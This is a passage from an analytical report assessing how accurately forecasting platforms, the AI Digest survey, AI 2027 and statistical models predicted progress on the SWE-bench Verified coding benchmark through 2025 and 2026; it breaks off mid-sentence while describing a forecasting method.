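A third question never produced a usable forecast. Metaculus' *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) opened on the same day as the 90% question and attracted one forecaster. Metaculus annulled it on 12 November 2024, which it does when a question's wording gives no clear way to settle it or when one of its assumptions turns out false. The page shows a "49% chance" instead of a date, so someone may have set it up as a yes-or-no question by mistake.

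### The best score of 2025

Metaculus had two identically titled questions about the best SWE-bench Verified score by the end of 2025. The first came from AI Digest's 2025 survey. In December 2024 it had only five forecasters, with a median of 79.8%, and its last estimate was 81.8%. The actual result was 80.9%, almost exactly midway between the two estimates.

The second question came from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and was open for eight days in February 2025. Its ten forecasters gave a median of 94.2% for the best system's score, 13.3 points above the actual 80.9%. A forecast that no system would beat o3's 71.7% that year would have been off by only 9.2 points.

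The student group was also too confident. A bell curve on the log-odds scale, fitted to the group's median and lower quartile, gives roughly a 5% chance of a result of 80.9% or less. The curve describes the group's forecast reasonably well, since it gives a 0.3% chance of a result below 64.6%, close to the 0.4% that Metaculus displayed. The miss could be due to chance, but it is much worse than the quartiles alone suggest.

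The two groups disagreed by 14 points about the same number, on the same website, within about two months. News can't explain much of this difference. OpenAI's announcement of o3 in late December might have raised expectations after the first five people answered, but the median on their question eventually rose by only two points.

An early price is available for the Manifold market that copied the survey's question. Manifold was then running a version with real prizes, and when it shut that programme down, it paid out the market at the prices of 12 February 2025, with more than ten months still to go. Traders gave 29% each to scores of 85–90% and 90–100%, and 24% to 75–85%, the range that contained the eventual result. If they had spread their probability evenly within each range, their median would have been about 86%, or 5 points too high.

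Those traders had looked closely at the leaderboard. One noted that the top score had risen from 54.2% to 62.2% in December and then stalled for over 30 days. Another thought that someone had either already beaten 75% in private or could do so with a couple of months of engineering, even without new models. That trader also thought the best score would probably exceed 90% if 3% of the tasks were faulty, but would not if 7% were. The result was about 9 points below 90%, so faulty tasks can't have been the only obstacle that year.

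The play-money version of the market continued, and by October 2025 its 51 traders gave 59% to the correct range. The question had become easier by then, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 77.2%, inside the range. Traders only had to judge whether some system would gain another 8 points in under three months. They still gave 36% to a result above 85%, which did not happen.

The other Manifold market on the 2025 score had an expected value of 85.4% and gave the range from 85% to 95% the highest probability, at 54%. In a Manifold comment later in the year, one trader questioned why anyone expected a "magical 11% leap" in three months when scores had risen only from about 71% to about 74% since o3. The trader was right, as scores rose by 6 points after GPT-5 and stayed below 85%. The dispute about parallel attempts doesn't matter for these markets, because Anthropic's best score using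 them, 82.0%, falls in the same ranges as 80.9%.

Manifold traders also bet on which laboratory would lead. *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* had 11 traders and resolved to Anthropic, whose final price was 95%. The rules counted only scores from a laboratory's own press release, so an unexpected result from an outside developer could not change the outcome. Claude Opus 4.5 had been public since November, so the final price is weak evidence of foresight.

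### Slow progress as a guide to 2026

A similar argument about slow progress failed a few months later. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* had put the probability of a score of 80% or more at about 78%. A trader questioned how anyone could expect a gain of about 25 points in ten months when GPT-5.4 had improved on GPT-5.2 by only about 2 points in three months. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 77.8% in April, and Claude Fable 5 reached 80.0% in June.

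In April the market's 15 traders had an expected value of 86%, with a 43% chance of a score of 90% or more and a 38% chance of one in the eighties. The market resolves on Scale AI's public leaderboard, where the top entries in October 2025 were Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7%. Laboratories have announced scores as high as 81.2% since April, but the market doesn't use them. A trader who predicts those scores correctly could still lose if the leaderboard lags behind or uses a weaker scaffold.

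Traders most clearly underestimated progress in Manifold's market on the year a model would reach 95% on SWE-bench Verified. In December 2025, they gave 4% to 2025, 41% to 2026 and 55% to later years. The most likely single year, 2026, was correct, but the median was around March 2027, about nine months after Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. Manifold displayed an even later expected date, 5 December 2027, because that figure is an average and the small probabilities on 2030 to 2032 make it later.

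This market had five traders at the time, who had traded 597 mana in total. By May 2026 it had eight, and Manifold's price for 2026 had doubled to 82%. Mythos Preview had by then come within six tasks of the threshold, with more than seven months left in the year, so traders needed very little insight to raise the price.

Another market's price depended on both the model's expected score and whether the benchmark would stay in use. Manifold's *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?* stood at 52% with 17 traders. After OpenAI abandoned Verified in February 2026, a trader asked what would happen if Anthropic never reported a score for the model. The creator replied only that a renamed or significantly updated benchmark would mean NO, whatever the score. A bot trading in the market then put the risk of losing that way at 10–15%, so the price understates what traders thought the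 model could do. The bot also bought YES, claiming that the model had already scored 82.1%, although no laboratory had announced a single-attempt score above 80.9% by then.

If a source changes its method substantially, Metaculus administrators instead usually settle the question by the old method or a similar source, and annul it if neither is available. This protects forecasters from losing because of a change of name, but it leaves some questions without an answer.

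### What can forecasts from so few people show?

Larger crowds on Metaculus were modestly more accurate than small ones. Across 626 yes-or-no questions, median forecasts by two to seven people had an average Brier score of 0.196, compared with 0.170 for those by 32 to 45 people. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Only 11 questions were in the smallest group. The forecast of 79.8% may well be informed even though only five people produced it.

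Nobody could have known in advance which small group of forecasters to believe. In February 2025, the median forecast was about 80% on one Metaculus question and 94% on another, and the second question had twice as many forecasters as the first had drawn in December. The average of the two medians, 87%, was about 6 points too high and close to what Manifold's traders thought at the time. It seems a fairer summary of the two platforms' view of 2025 than the most or least accurate of these numbers.

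Play money is probably a smaller problem than the lack of traders. The version with real prizes did no better on the 2025 score. It attracted 15 people, compared with 51 for the play-money version, and the equivalent of about $314 in trades. One user complained that it was only possible to "bet pennies". Manifold advertises that its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average, but that figure covers the whole site. It doesn't show that a market is accurate when it has five traders, or when it gives a score of 60% a higher probability than a score of 50%.

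The questions also aren't independent. Two Metaculus questions and two Manifold markets depended on the best Verified score of 2025, so one result determined how accurate all four looked. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview four months earlier, the Harvard group's 94.2% forecast would have been nearly perfect and the 79.8% forecast would have been 14 points too low, though the forecasters' reasoning would have been the same. Leaving aside questions with unclear rules, the two platforms provide perhaps four separate tests: the best score of 2024, the best score of 2025, and the dates of reaching 90% and 95%.

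On those four questions, the forecasts were slightly too high for 2024 and mostly too high for 2025. The dates forecast for reaching 90% were too early, and the date for 95% was too late. The 90% forecasts were made during a year of fast progress and the 95% forecast in the middle of the slow winter, so both groups may have expected the recent pace to continue. This explanation is only plausible, since one group had 13 people and the other had five.

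## How accurate was the AI Digest survey for 2025?

The AI Digest survey drew far more people than any of the Metaculus or Manifold questions about SWE-bench. It had 421 respondents, and 378 of them forecast the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 88%, about 7 points above the actual score of 80.9%. The much smaller group that answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* came closer, with a last estimate of 81.8%.

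### The respondents and the question

AI Digest ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 with two researchers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Binksmith and colleagues advertised it on Twitter, on their mailing list and among people they knew. A few well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in some of their followers. The respondents were therefore self-selected and don't represent AI researchers or the public.

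According to Epoch AI's January 2026 review of the results, about 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey defined this as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Most people with these views expect fast progress, so a forecast on the high side isn't surprising.

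The question asked for the highest score that any system would reach on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The rules, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, allowed any scaffold or elicitation technique that didn't give the system an unfair advantage over a human engineer. Examples of unfair advantages were internet access that the human lacked and, with pass@k, grading by the hidden tests.

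The rules were less clear about other parallel-attempt scores and, read literally, might have allowed Anthropic's 82.0%. That would have reduced the error only from 7.1 points to 6.0.

Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Although the typical best guess for SWE-bench Verified was too high, 87% of the 146 valid intervals contained the actual score of 80.9%. This was a much better result than the Harvard group's on Metaculus.

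### How much progress did respondents expect?

Progress was about half as large as the respondents expected, assuming they all started from o3's 71.7%. They expected a gain of 16.3 percentage points, and the actual gain was 9.2, or 56% of that. In log-odds, they expected a gain of 1.06, and the actual gain was 0.51, or 48%.

Many respondents were told that the best score was 55%, which came from Amazon's coding agent. OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks into the survey, and AI Digest then changed the reference figure to 71.7%. It later rejected o3's score in favour of 62%, so respondents had seen either a figure that was soon out of date or one that the organisers didn't accept.

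The starting figure makes a large difference to how bad the forecast looks:

| Starting score | Expected gain | Actual gain | Share of expected gain, in points | Share of expected gain, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (first figure shown) | 33.0 points | 25.9 points | 78% | 69% |
| 62% (best score accepted for December 2024) | 26.0 points | 18.9 points | 73% | 63% |
| 71.7% (figure shown after o3) | 16.3 points | 9.2 points | 56% | 48% |

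Most respondents had probably seen or heard about o3's score. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the rankings of several of its staff, which show that 138 of the 413 people ranked answered before o3 and 275 after. The bottom row of the table is therefore the best fit for about two-thirds of them.

The starting figure that AI Digest gave respondents, 71.7%, probably does not explain most of the error. Even the version of o3 that OpenAI released scored 69.1%, so 71.7% was at most slightly too high. If respondents had started from 62% and expected the same gain in log-odds, they would have forecast about 82.5%, less than 2 points above the result. That would suggest they judged the pace of progress well but were given the wrong starting point.

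Respondents who answered before the announcement probably pulled the median down. Epoch AI notes that some of the lower forecasts started from 55%. Without those forecasts, the median would presumably have been above 88% and the error would have been larger.

Combining the two groups can also make a forecast look better than it was. The survey's median for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%, because the two groups' errors cancelled out. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

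### Why respondents aimed high

Some respondents expected a high score because SWE-bench tasks suit reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, or because laboratories put a lot of effort into this benchmark. Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model, and some people's job is to raise the score. Other respondents expected progress to follow the usual S-shaped curve, with the best score climbing quickly from 72% to around 90% and then leveling off.

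The reviewer at Epoch AI thought all three arguments were broadly right and found it "slightly puzzling" that scores didn't get closer to 90%. Too few tasks seemed faulty to explain the shortfall. Epoch AI also found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model in its own runs. The median respondent therefore expected one system to solve slightly more tasks than all of those models had solved between them.

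The S-curve argument supports a high score eventually, but it can't be used to predict whether the last 15 points will take six months or eighteen. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to pass 88%, on 7 April 2026, about 14 weeks after the survey's deadline. Respondents who expected scores to get near 90% were right that this would happen but expected it too soon.

This also makes the error look less serious than the 48% figure suggests. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of the error, which it said might just be chance. The AI Futures Project took it a little more seriously. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) called progress on SWE-bench Verified "surprisingly slow" and cited the survey as a second forecast that had been too high. It appeared in February 2026, when the best score had barely moved for months. There would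 have been less reason for surprise two months later.

### The same people on other benchmarks

The median forecast was too high on only one of the survey's five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for every question with a numerical answer. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

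| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
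| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On average, about 77% of respondents' intervals contained the result, close to the 80% target. The share for OSWorld may be slightly off because Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review.

Cybench is the most useful comparison for SWE-bench Verified. Respondents expected almost the same improvement in log-odds on both benchmarks, 1.11 on Cybench and 1.06 on SWE-bench Verified (starting from o3's score). The actual gains were 2.14 on Cybench and 0.51 on SWE-bench Verified. The same people, answering in the same weeks, underestimated progress on Cybench, so a general tendency to expect too much from AI can't explain why they overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified.

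Part of the Cybench error came from another outdated starting figure. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also contributed to the error by judging that the tasks looked hard and not extending the existing trend. Many expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, since these would suggest that a model could help with cyberattacks. But Anthropic published a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that the company had managed to set up.

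Respondents with high OSWorld forecasts thought that more engineering effort would solve the tasks, while those with low forecasts thought that models would struggle to interpret what was on the screen. Epoch AI thinks that the second group overestimated this difficulty, because models can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. The result is hard to compare with the starting score because a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks.

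The close result on RE-Bench is also less certain than it looks. The 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximums for the seven tasks. They probably hadn't considered that the benchmark had a maximum.

### Revenue, risk and public concern

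The survey's largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue multiplied by 12). The median forecast was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

An outdated starting figure contributed to the error here too. The $4.7 billion that respondents saw included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. Growth at that rate from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year, which few respondents expected.

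Some people may have mistakenly forecast total revenue for the year, which would be lower than annualised revenue. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made this mistake and predicted about $17 billion. Cotra later decided that the misreading hadn't mattered, because the forecast came from multiplying AI Digest's starting figure by an expected growth rate. Of the 33 written explanations that Epoch AI examined, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

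Cotra's forecasts missed in much the same way as the survey's medians for SWE-bench and revenue. They were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low on revenue. Cotra submitted them on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 was announced, so excitement about o3 can't have caused the high forecasts.

Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI dropped one of the four categories, persuasion, before the year ended. For the other three, respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to support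 a strong conclusion.

Resolving the weapons question also required judgement. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Epoch AI later listed it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original standard.

### Did people with shorter timelines do better?

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Across the five benchmarks, the first group's average score under the survey's scoring system was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected such AI later. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the gap is tiny. Epoch AI's test gave a p-value of 0.39, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time if the groups were equally accurate.

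The AI Futures Project's staff, who are known for expecting fast progress, did well overall. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Vollmer did worst relative to other respondents on the SWE-bench Verified question, where his forecast was too high. Eli Lifland, who decided how to settle and score the questions, kept his own entry anonymous.

When it announced the next survey, the AI Futures Project suggested that, since the benchmark forecasts had been accurate, the world was "naively" on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date. The caveat is warranted because people who expected human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks just as well. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about the date if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do real jobs.

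### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The software engineering question no longer uses any version of SWE-bench and instead asks about time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need, in hours, for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Respondents forecast how many months the horizon would take to double.

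Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies the question, and a trader quoted the method for settling it. The resolver takes the models that set a new record in the 12 months up to the latest record and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons against their release dates. The doubling time is ln(2) divided by the line's slope. Using several models reduces the effect of one lucky measurement, but it also means forecasters have to predict both when records will come and how high they will be.

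In March 2026, the market's 63 traders gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under three months, 52% to one between three and four and a half months, and most of the rest to slower growth. That puts their median at about 3.9 months. They mostly expected the recent pace to continue. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months for 2025, and the trader calculated 3.7 months for the year up to Claude Opus 4.6.

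Cotra expected slower growth. At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. That would require a doubling about every 5.2 months. By spring this forecast was starting to look cautious. The AI Futures Project reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI agents had improved at coding faster than it expected over the previous three to five months.

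The doubling-time question doesn't resolve until 31 December 2026, but several related measures have already passed or come close to the levels forecasters expected by then. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reported that the best FrontierMath score reached 94% by September, while Cotra had expected about 80% by December. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Cotra's median for December, which also included xAI, was $110 billion.

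A time horizon has no maximum, so it avoids the crowding near 100% that made SWE-bench Verified hard to forecast. However, METR can only measure horizons for which it has long enough tasks. Cotra noted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. If the horizon doubled every three months from the level of Claude Opus 4.5, it would reach about 77 hours within a year, or nearly two working weeks. The rules allow the resolver to use an updated set of tasks if METR releases one of comparable difficulty.

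## Did AI 2027 and other published predictions come true?

In November 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would "probably be at 90%" on SWE-bench in another year. The best score in November 2025 was 80.9%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the prediction was 9 points too high. Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% in April 2026, about five months later than Amodei expected.

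In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei reached the number by extending a trend, recalling that the best score had risen from 3% or 4% at the beginning of the year to about 50%. He added that it "might even be less than that", which could mean a lower score or a shorter wait. The word "even" makes a shorter wait more likely, and if so, the prediction missed by more than it seems. Amodei also described several ways progress could stall, such as a shortage of training data, but would have bet against most of them.

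The 3% was a score on the original SWE-bench and the 50% was a score on Verified, which is easier, so comparing them exaggerates the trend. Judging by GPT-4o's scores on the two sets, 3% on the original corresponds to about 7% on Verified. A straight line in log-odds from 7% to 49% over ten months still reaches about 95% a year later, so the 90% forecast was below the trend. The forecast was too high because progress slowed to a bit less than half its earlier pace, not because of the change in benchmark.

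### A bet and a curve from 2024

A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Devin* was far more optimistic. Soon after Cognition announced Devin's 13.86% score in March 2024, the commenter bet a friend at even odds that an agent would score at least 80% within six months. The commenter lost and paid. In October 2024, the best single-attempt score was 49%, even on the easier Verified set.

Another reader had objected that no model could probably score 80% on the original benchmark, because some tests require a method name that the issue never mentions. The loser of the bet later agreed, and concluded that people should understand a benchmark deeply before betting on it.

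A commenter in the same thread fitted a polynomial (a curve such as a + bt + ct², where t is time) to SWE-bench scores by model release date. The curve reached at least 80% by November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 80% that month. The comment probably dates from around August 2024, since a reply mentions that the bet had a month left to run.

This involved a lot of luck. Verified had just come out, so the curve was probably based on scores from the original benchmark, where the best result at the end of 2024 was still about 29%. A polynomial also has no ceiling, so a curve that is still rising steeply at 80% will soon predict scores above 100%. The commenter called the method "very naive" and warned that models might have seen the tasks in training.

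*SWE-Bench Projection Methodology* (2025), a page on a personal website dated 9 August, may have made predictions that were too low. It projects the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus models through 2027 from growth in computing power and in the amount of text a model can take in at once. Its author later marked the projections as "significantly exceeded" by November's results. Opus had risen from 74.5% to 80.9% by then, so the author must have expected a score below 80.9%. But a note from December calls the same method "remarkably accurate", and the two verdicts are hard to reconcile.

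### The 85% forecast in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become good enough at research to speed up their own development. By March 2027 the systems can do the work of the best human programmers, and by December they are much better than people at every mental task. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who also helped run the AI Digest survey.

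The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* mentions SWE-bench in its opening chapter, which is about the "stumbling agents" of mid-2025. Its coding agents take instructions over Slack or Teams and make substantial code changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or days of work, but they are expensive and unreliable. A footnote in the copy posted on LessWrong compares these agents to Devin and adds, "We forecast that mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified."

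The story appeared on 3 April 2025, so the forecast was for only a few months ahead. Nothing later in the plot depends on it. It indicates how capable the authors expected the first useful coding agents to be, and it was one of only two benchmark scores they forecast for mid-2025.

AI 2027 based its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending straight-line trends, including trends in benchmark scores. Other people who did this got nearly the same answer. In July 2025 a LessWrong user, Aaron Staley, listed the single-attempt scores of successive Claude Sonnet models, which rose from 33.4% to 49.0%, 62.3% and then 72.7% over 11 months, or about 3.5 points a month. At that rate, the score would reach 83% by the end of August. A similar calculation from the official leaderboard gave 82%.

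The best single-attempt score at the end of August was 74.9%. It had risen by only about 2 points since May, while the straight-line extrapolation predicted a rise of more than 10. Extrapolating in a straight line would therefore have produced most of the same error as AI 2027, so the error is little evidence of whether its authors were unusually optimistic about AI.

Staley's own judgement was more accurate than the trend lines. Staley doubted that any model would reach 85% by the end of August, because a new Claude seemed unlikely by then and the larger Claude Opus 4 was no better than Sonnet. Anthropic did release Claude Opus 4.1 that month, but it scored only 74.5%.

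### Was 85% what the authors expected?

In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people across the board), but that their medians were somewhat later. In July 2025, Lifland put the team's medians at roughly 2028 to 2033.

Lifland explained the difference in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. The story's timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but his median had moved later by publication, and moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Elsewhere, one of the authors described the story's early forecasts as a best guess if AGI were to arrive as soon as it does in the story.

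This means the authors may have expected a bit less than 85%, but that can't explain most of the miss. Suppose they thought AI would match the best programmers in mid-2028, about 39 months after publication, rather than 23 as in the story. If all earlier progress slowed proportionally, the 13-point gain forecast by the end of August would shrink to about 8 points. Starting from the 72% they later used, the forecast would have been 80%, still 5 points too high.

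Readers also pointed out that a scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time tends to finish too early. A step can take much longer than expected but only a little less time, because its duration can't fall below zero. This is a good reason to distrust the scenario's final date, but a weak defence of the 85% forecast, which comes at the start of the chain.

### Which scores should count?

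AI 2027 didn't give the best score as of April 2025, and a 10-point miss looks better or worse depending on that score. The table shows four possible starting scores and the progress that followed from each.

| Scores counted | April 2025 | End of August 2025 | Gain needed to reach 85% | Actual gain | Share of needed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' single attempts | 62.3% | 74.9% | 22.7 points | 12.6 points | 56% |
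| Official leaderboard | 65.4% | 75.2% | 19.6 points | 9.8 points | 50% |
| Anthropic's parallel attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 14.7 points | 9.9 points | 67% |
| The authors' own grading | 72% | 74.5% | 13 points | 2.5 points | 19% |

The first three rows each compare similar scores, and all show progress at half to two-thirds of the forecast pace. The authors' own figures make their forecast look much worse. Their 72% starting point is presumably the disputed 71.7% for the unreleased version of o3. Grading from 72% counts the months other models spent catching up with o3 as almost no progress. But if the authors had 72% in mind when they wrote the footnote, it is the right starting point for judging what they expected.

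The strongest defense of the forecast came from *Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 LessWrong post, which counted the 82.0% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored using parallel attempts. The post argued that a benchmark measures what AI can do regardless of cost, and that no amount of money could have bought such a score a year earlier.

A commenter disagreed for three reasons. Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many solutions it generated per task, so its method might cost more than paying a person. The model that selected the solutions might not work as well outside the projects in SWE-bench. And Anthropic's 70.3% from parallel attempts wasn't on the official leaderboard when AI 2027 came out, which suggests the authors hadn't been thinking of such scores.

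The cost objection matters for predicting when companies will use AI for real work, but less for predicting what AI can do at all. AI 2027's self-assessment settles which kind of score the forecast meant, because it used a single-attempt score of 74.5% when parallel attempts had scored above 80%. The forecast would have been wrong either way, because those higher scores were also below 85%.

In the comments on *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, one reader applied a much stricter test and compared the 85% forecast with Claude Opus 4's score of about 67% in a minimal scaffold, a miss of about 18 points. But AI 2027 was forecasting the best agents, and a fair test of progress would also need a starting score from the same minimal scaffold, which would have been lower than any in the table.

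### How late was 85%?

The forecast's deadline, "mid 2025", was also unclear. In *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, the LessWrong user wingspan (2025) checked the forecast on 18 July 2025 and found a best score of 75% on the official leaderboard. Lifland replied that "mid 2025" meant the end of August, and apologised for not having made this clear.

The choice of deadline hardly affects the size of the miss. The best single-attempt score was 72.7% at the start of July and 74.9% at the end of August, so the forecast was 12 points too high at the earlier date and 10 points too high at the later one. The choice of deadline has more effect on the length of the delay.

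In October, *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario's August predictions had come true in September, late by "weeks, not months". This was roughly right for the other benchmark, OSWorld, where AI 2027 had forecast 65% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% at the end of September, although on a revised version of the test. It was wrong for SWE-bench, where scores were still 3 points below the forecast and took another six months to reach it.

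Even people who thought AI 2027 was too optimistic expected a shorter delay. wingspan suggested the scenario's milestones might take six months from publication instead of three. A sceptical commenter on the October post thought it reasonable to expect the forecast scores in October or November 2025.

The commenter who rejected parallel attempts came much closer. Anthropic's scores from parallel attempts had risen by only 1.8 points in four months, and at that rate the remaining 3 points to 85% would take almost seven more months. It actually took about six. But the reasoning was only partly right, because scores stalled over the winter and then jumped well past 85% instead of rising steadily.

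Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on 7 April 2026 was the first above 85%. That was just over seven months after the end of August 2025, or about nine months after the start of July. Anthropic's first generally available model above 85%, Claude Opus 4.7, came a little later. A later comment on the October post put the delay at 10 to 12 months, which fits Mythos Preview's date only if "mid-2025" began in May or early June.

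### The authors' own grade

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded all of AI 2027's numerical predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. It based this on a "pace of progress" multiplier for each prediction. A multiplier of 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

The scenario required SWE-bench scores to rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, in about five months, but they rose 2.5 points, to 74.5%. Dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain gives a multiplier of 0.19. The multiplier is also the ratio of predicted to actual time. At a steady pace toward 85%, scores would have reached 74.5% in about four weeks, but they took five months.

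A multiplier can also be based on when scores reached 85%. The scenario allowed 150 days from publication to the end of August, but scores took 369 days to reach that level, which gives a multiplier of 0.41. The two methods would agree if scores had risen at a steady rate, but scores rose unevenly.

SWE-bench scores were one of the measures that progressed most slowly relative to AI 2027's predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario, and time horizons for coding tasks kept pace with one version of the AI 2027 forecast. OpenAI's valuation was behind the scenario. It was $500 billion in October 2025, a level the scenario's leading company reached in June.

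The overall grade depends on how these multipliers are averaged. A simple average over all 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project preferred to group the predictions into categories first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and this gave lower grades, between 58% and 66%. It preferred this method because it was mainly unsure how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power, which forecasts of computing power don't test.

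They then used the 65% to adjust the scenario's dates. The final rise from automated coding to superintelligence originally started 21 months after publication and ended after 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so they adjusted the range further, to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

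The SWE-bench result alone would be a poor basis for this kind of adjustment. With a multiplier of 0.19, automated coding wouldn't arrive until 2034. In July 2025 Lifland had accepted that the early misses were a reason to expect slightly slower progress, but thought a few data points weren't enough to show that the scenario's timeline was unlikely.

The SWE-bench multiplier also depends heavily on the grading date. The scenario's forecast can be extended past August by assuming that the log-odds keep rising at the same rate, though the authors never did this. Starting from 72%, actual progress was then 0.16 times as fast as the scenario's by the end of August 2025 and 0.26 times as fast by 6 April 2026. The multiplier rose to 0.92 the next day, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's score.

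## How well did statistical forecasting models do?

A statistical model forecasts a benchmark score by fitting a curve to past results and extending it. The most detailed statistical forecast for SWE-bench Verified came out in February 2025. For the start of 2026, it predicted 87% for the best systems, which was 6 points too high, and 54% for models in a simple scaffold, which was about 23 points too low. It also predicted that the best systems would reach 90% around March 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview passed that mark on 7 April.

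### From release date to score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods and chose one. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published the paper on 24 February 2025.

Three of the methods start from a model's release date, and three start from its training compute, the total calculation used to train it. From either one, a method can predict the benchmark score directly, or it can first predict the model's general capability and then convert that into a score. Pimpale and colleagues used two measures of general capability, so there are two direct methods and four indirect ones.

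One measure is the first principal component of a model's scores on several benchmarks, which is a weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can. The other is an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. As in chess, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%.

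For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers went from release date to Elo rating to score. The first step is a straight line. If t is the date and E is the rating of the best model at that date, then
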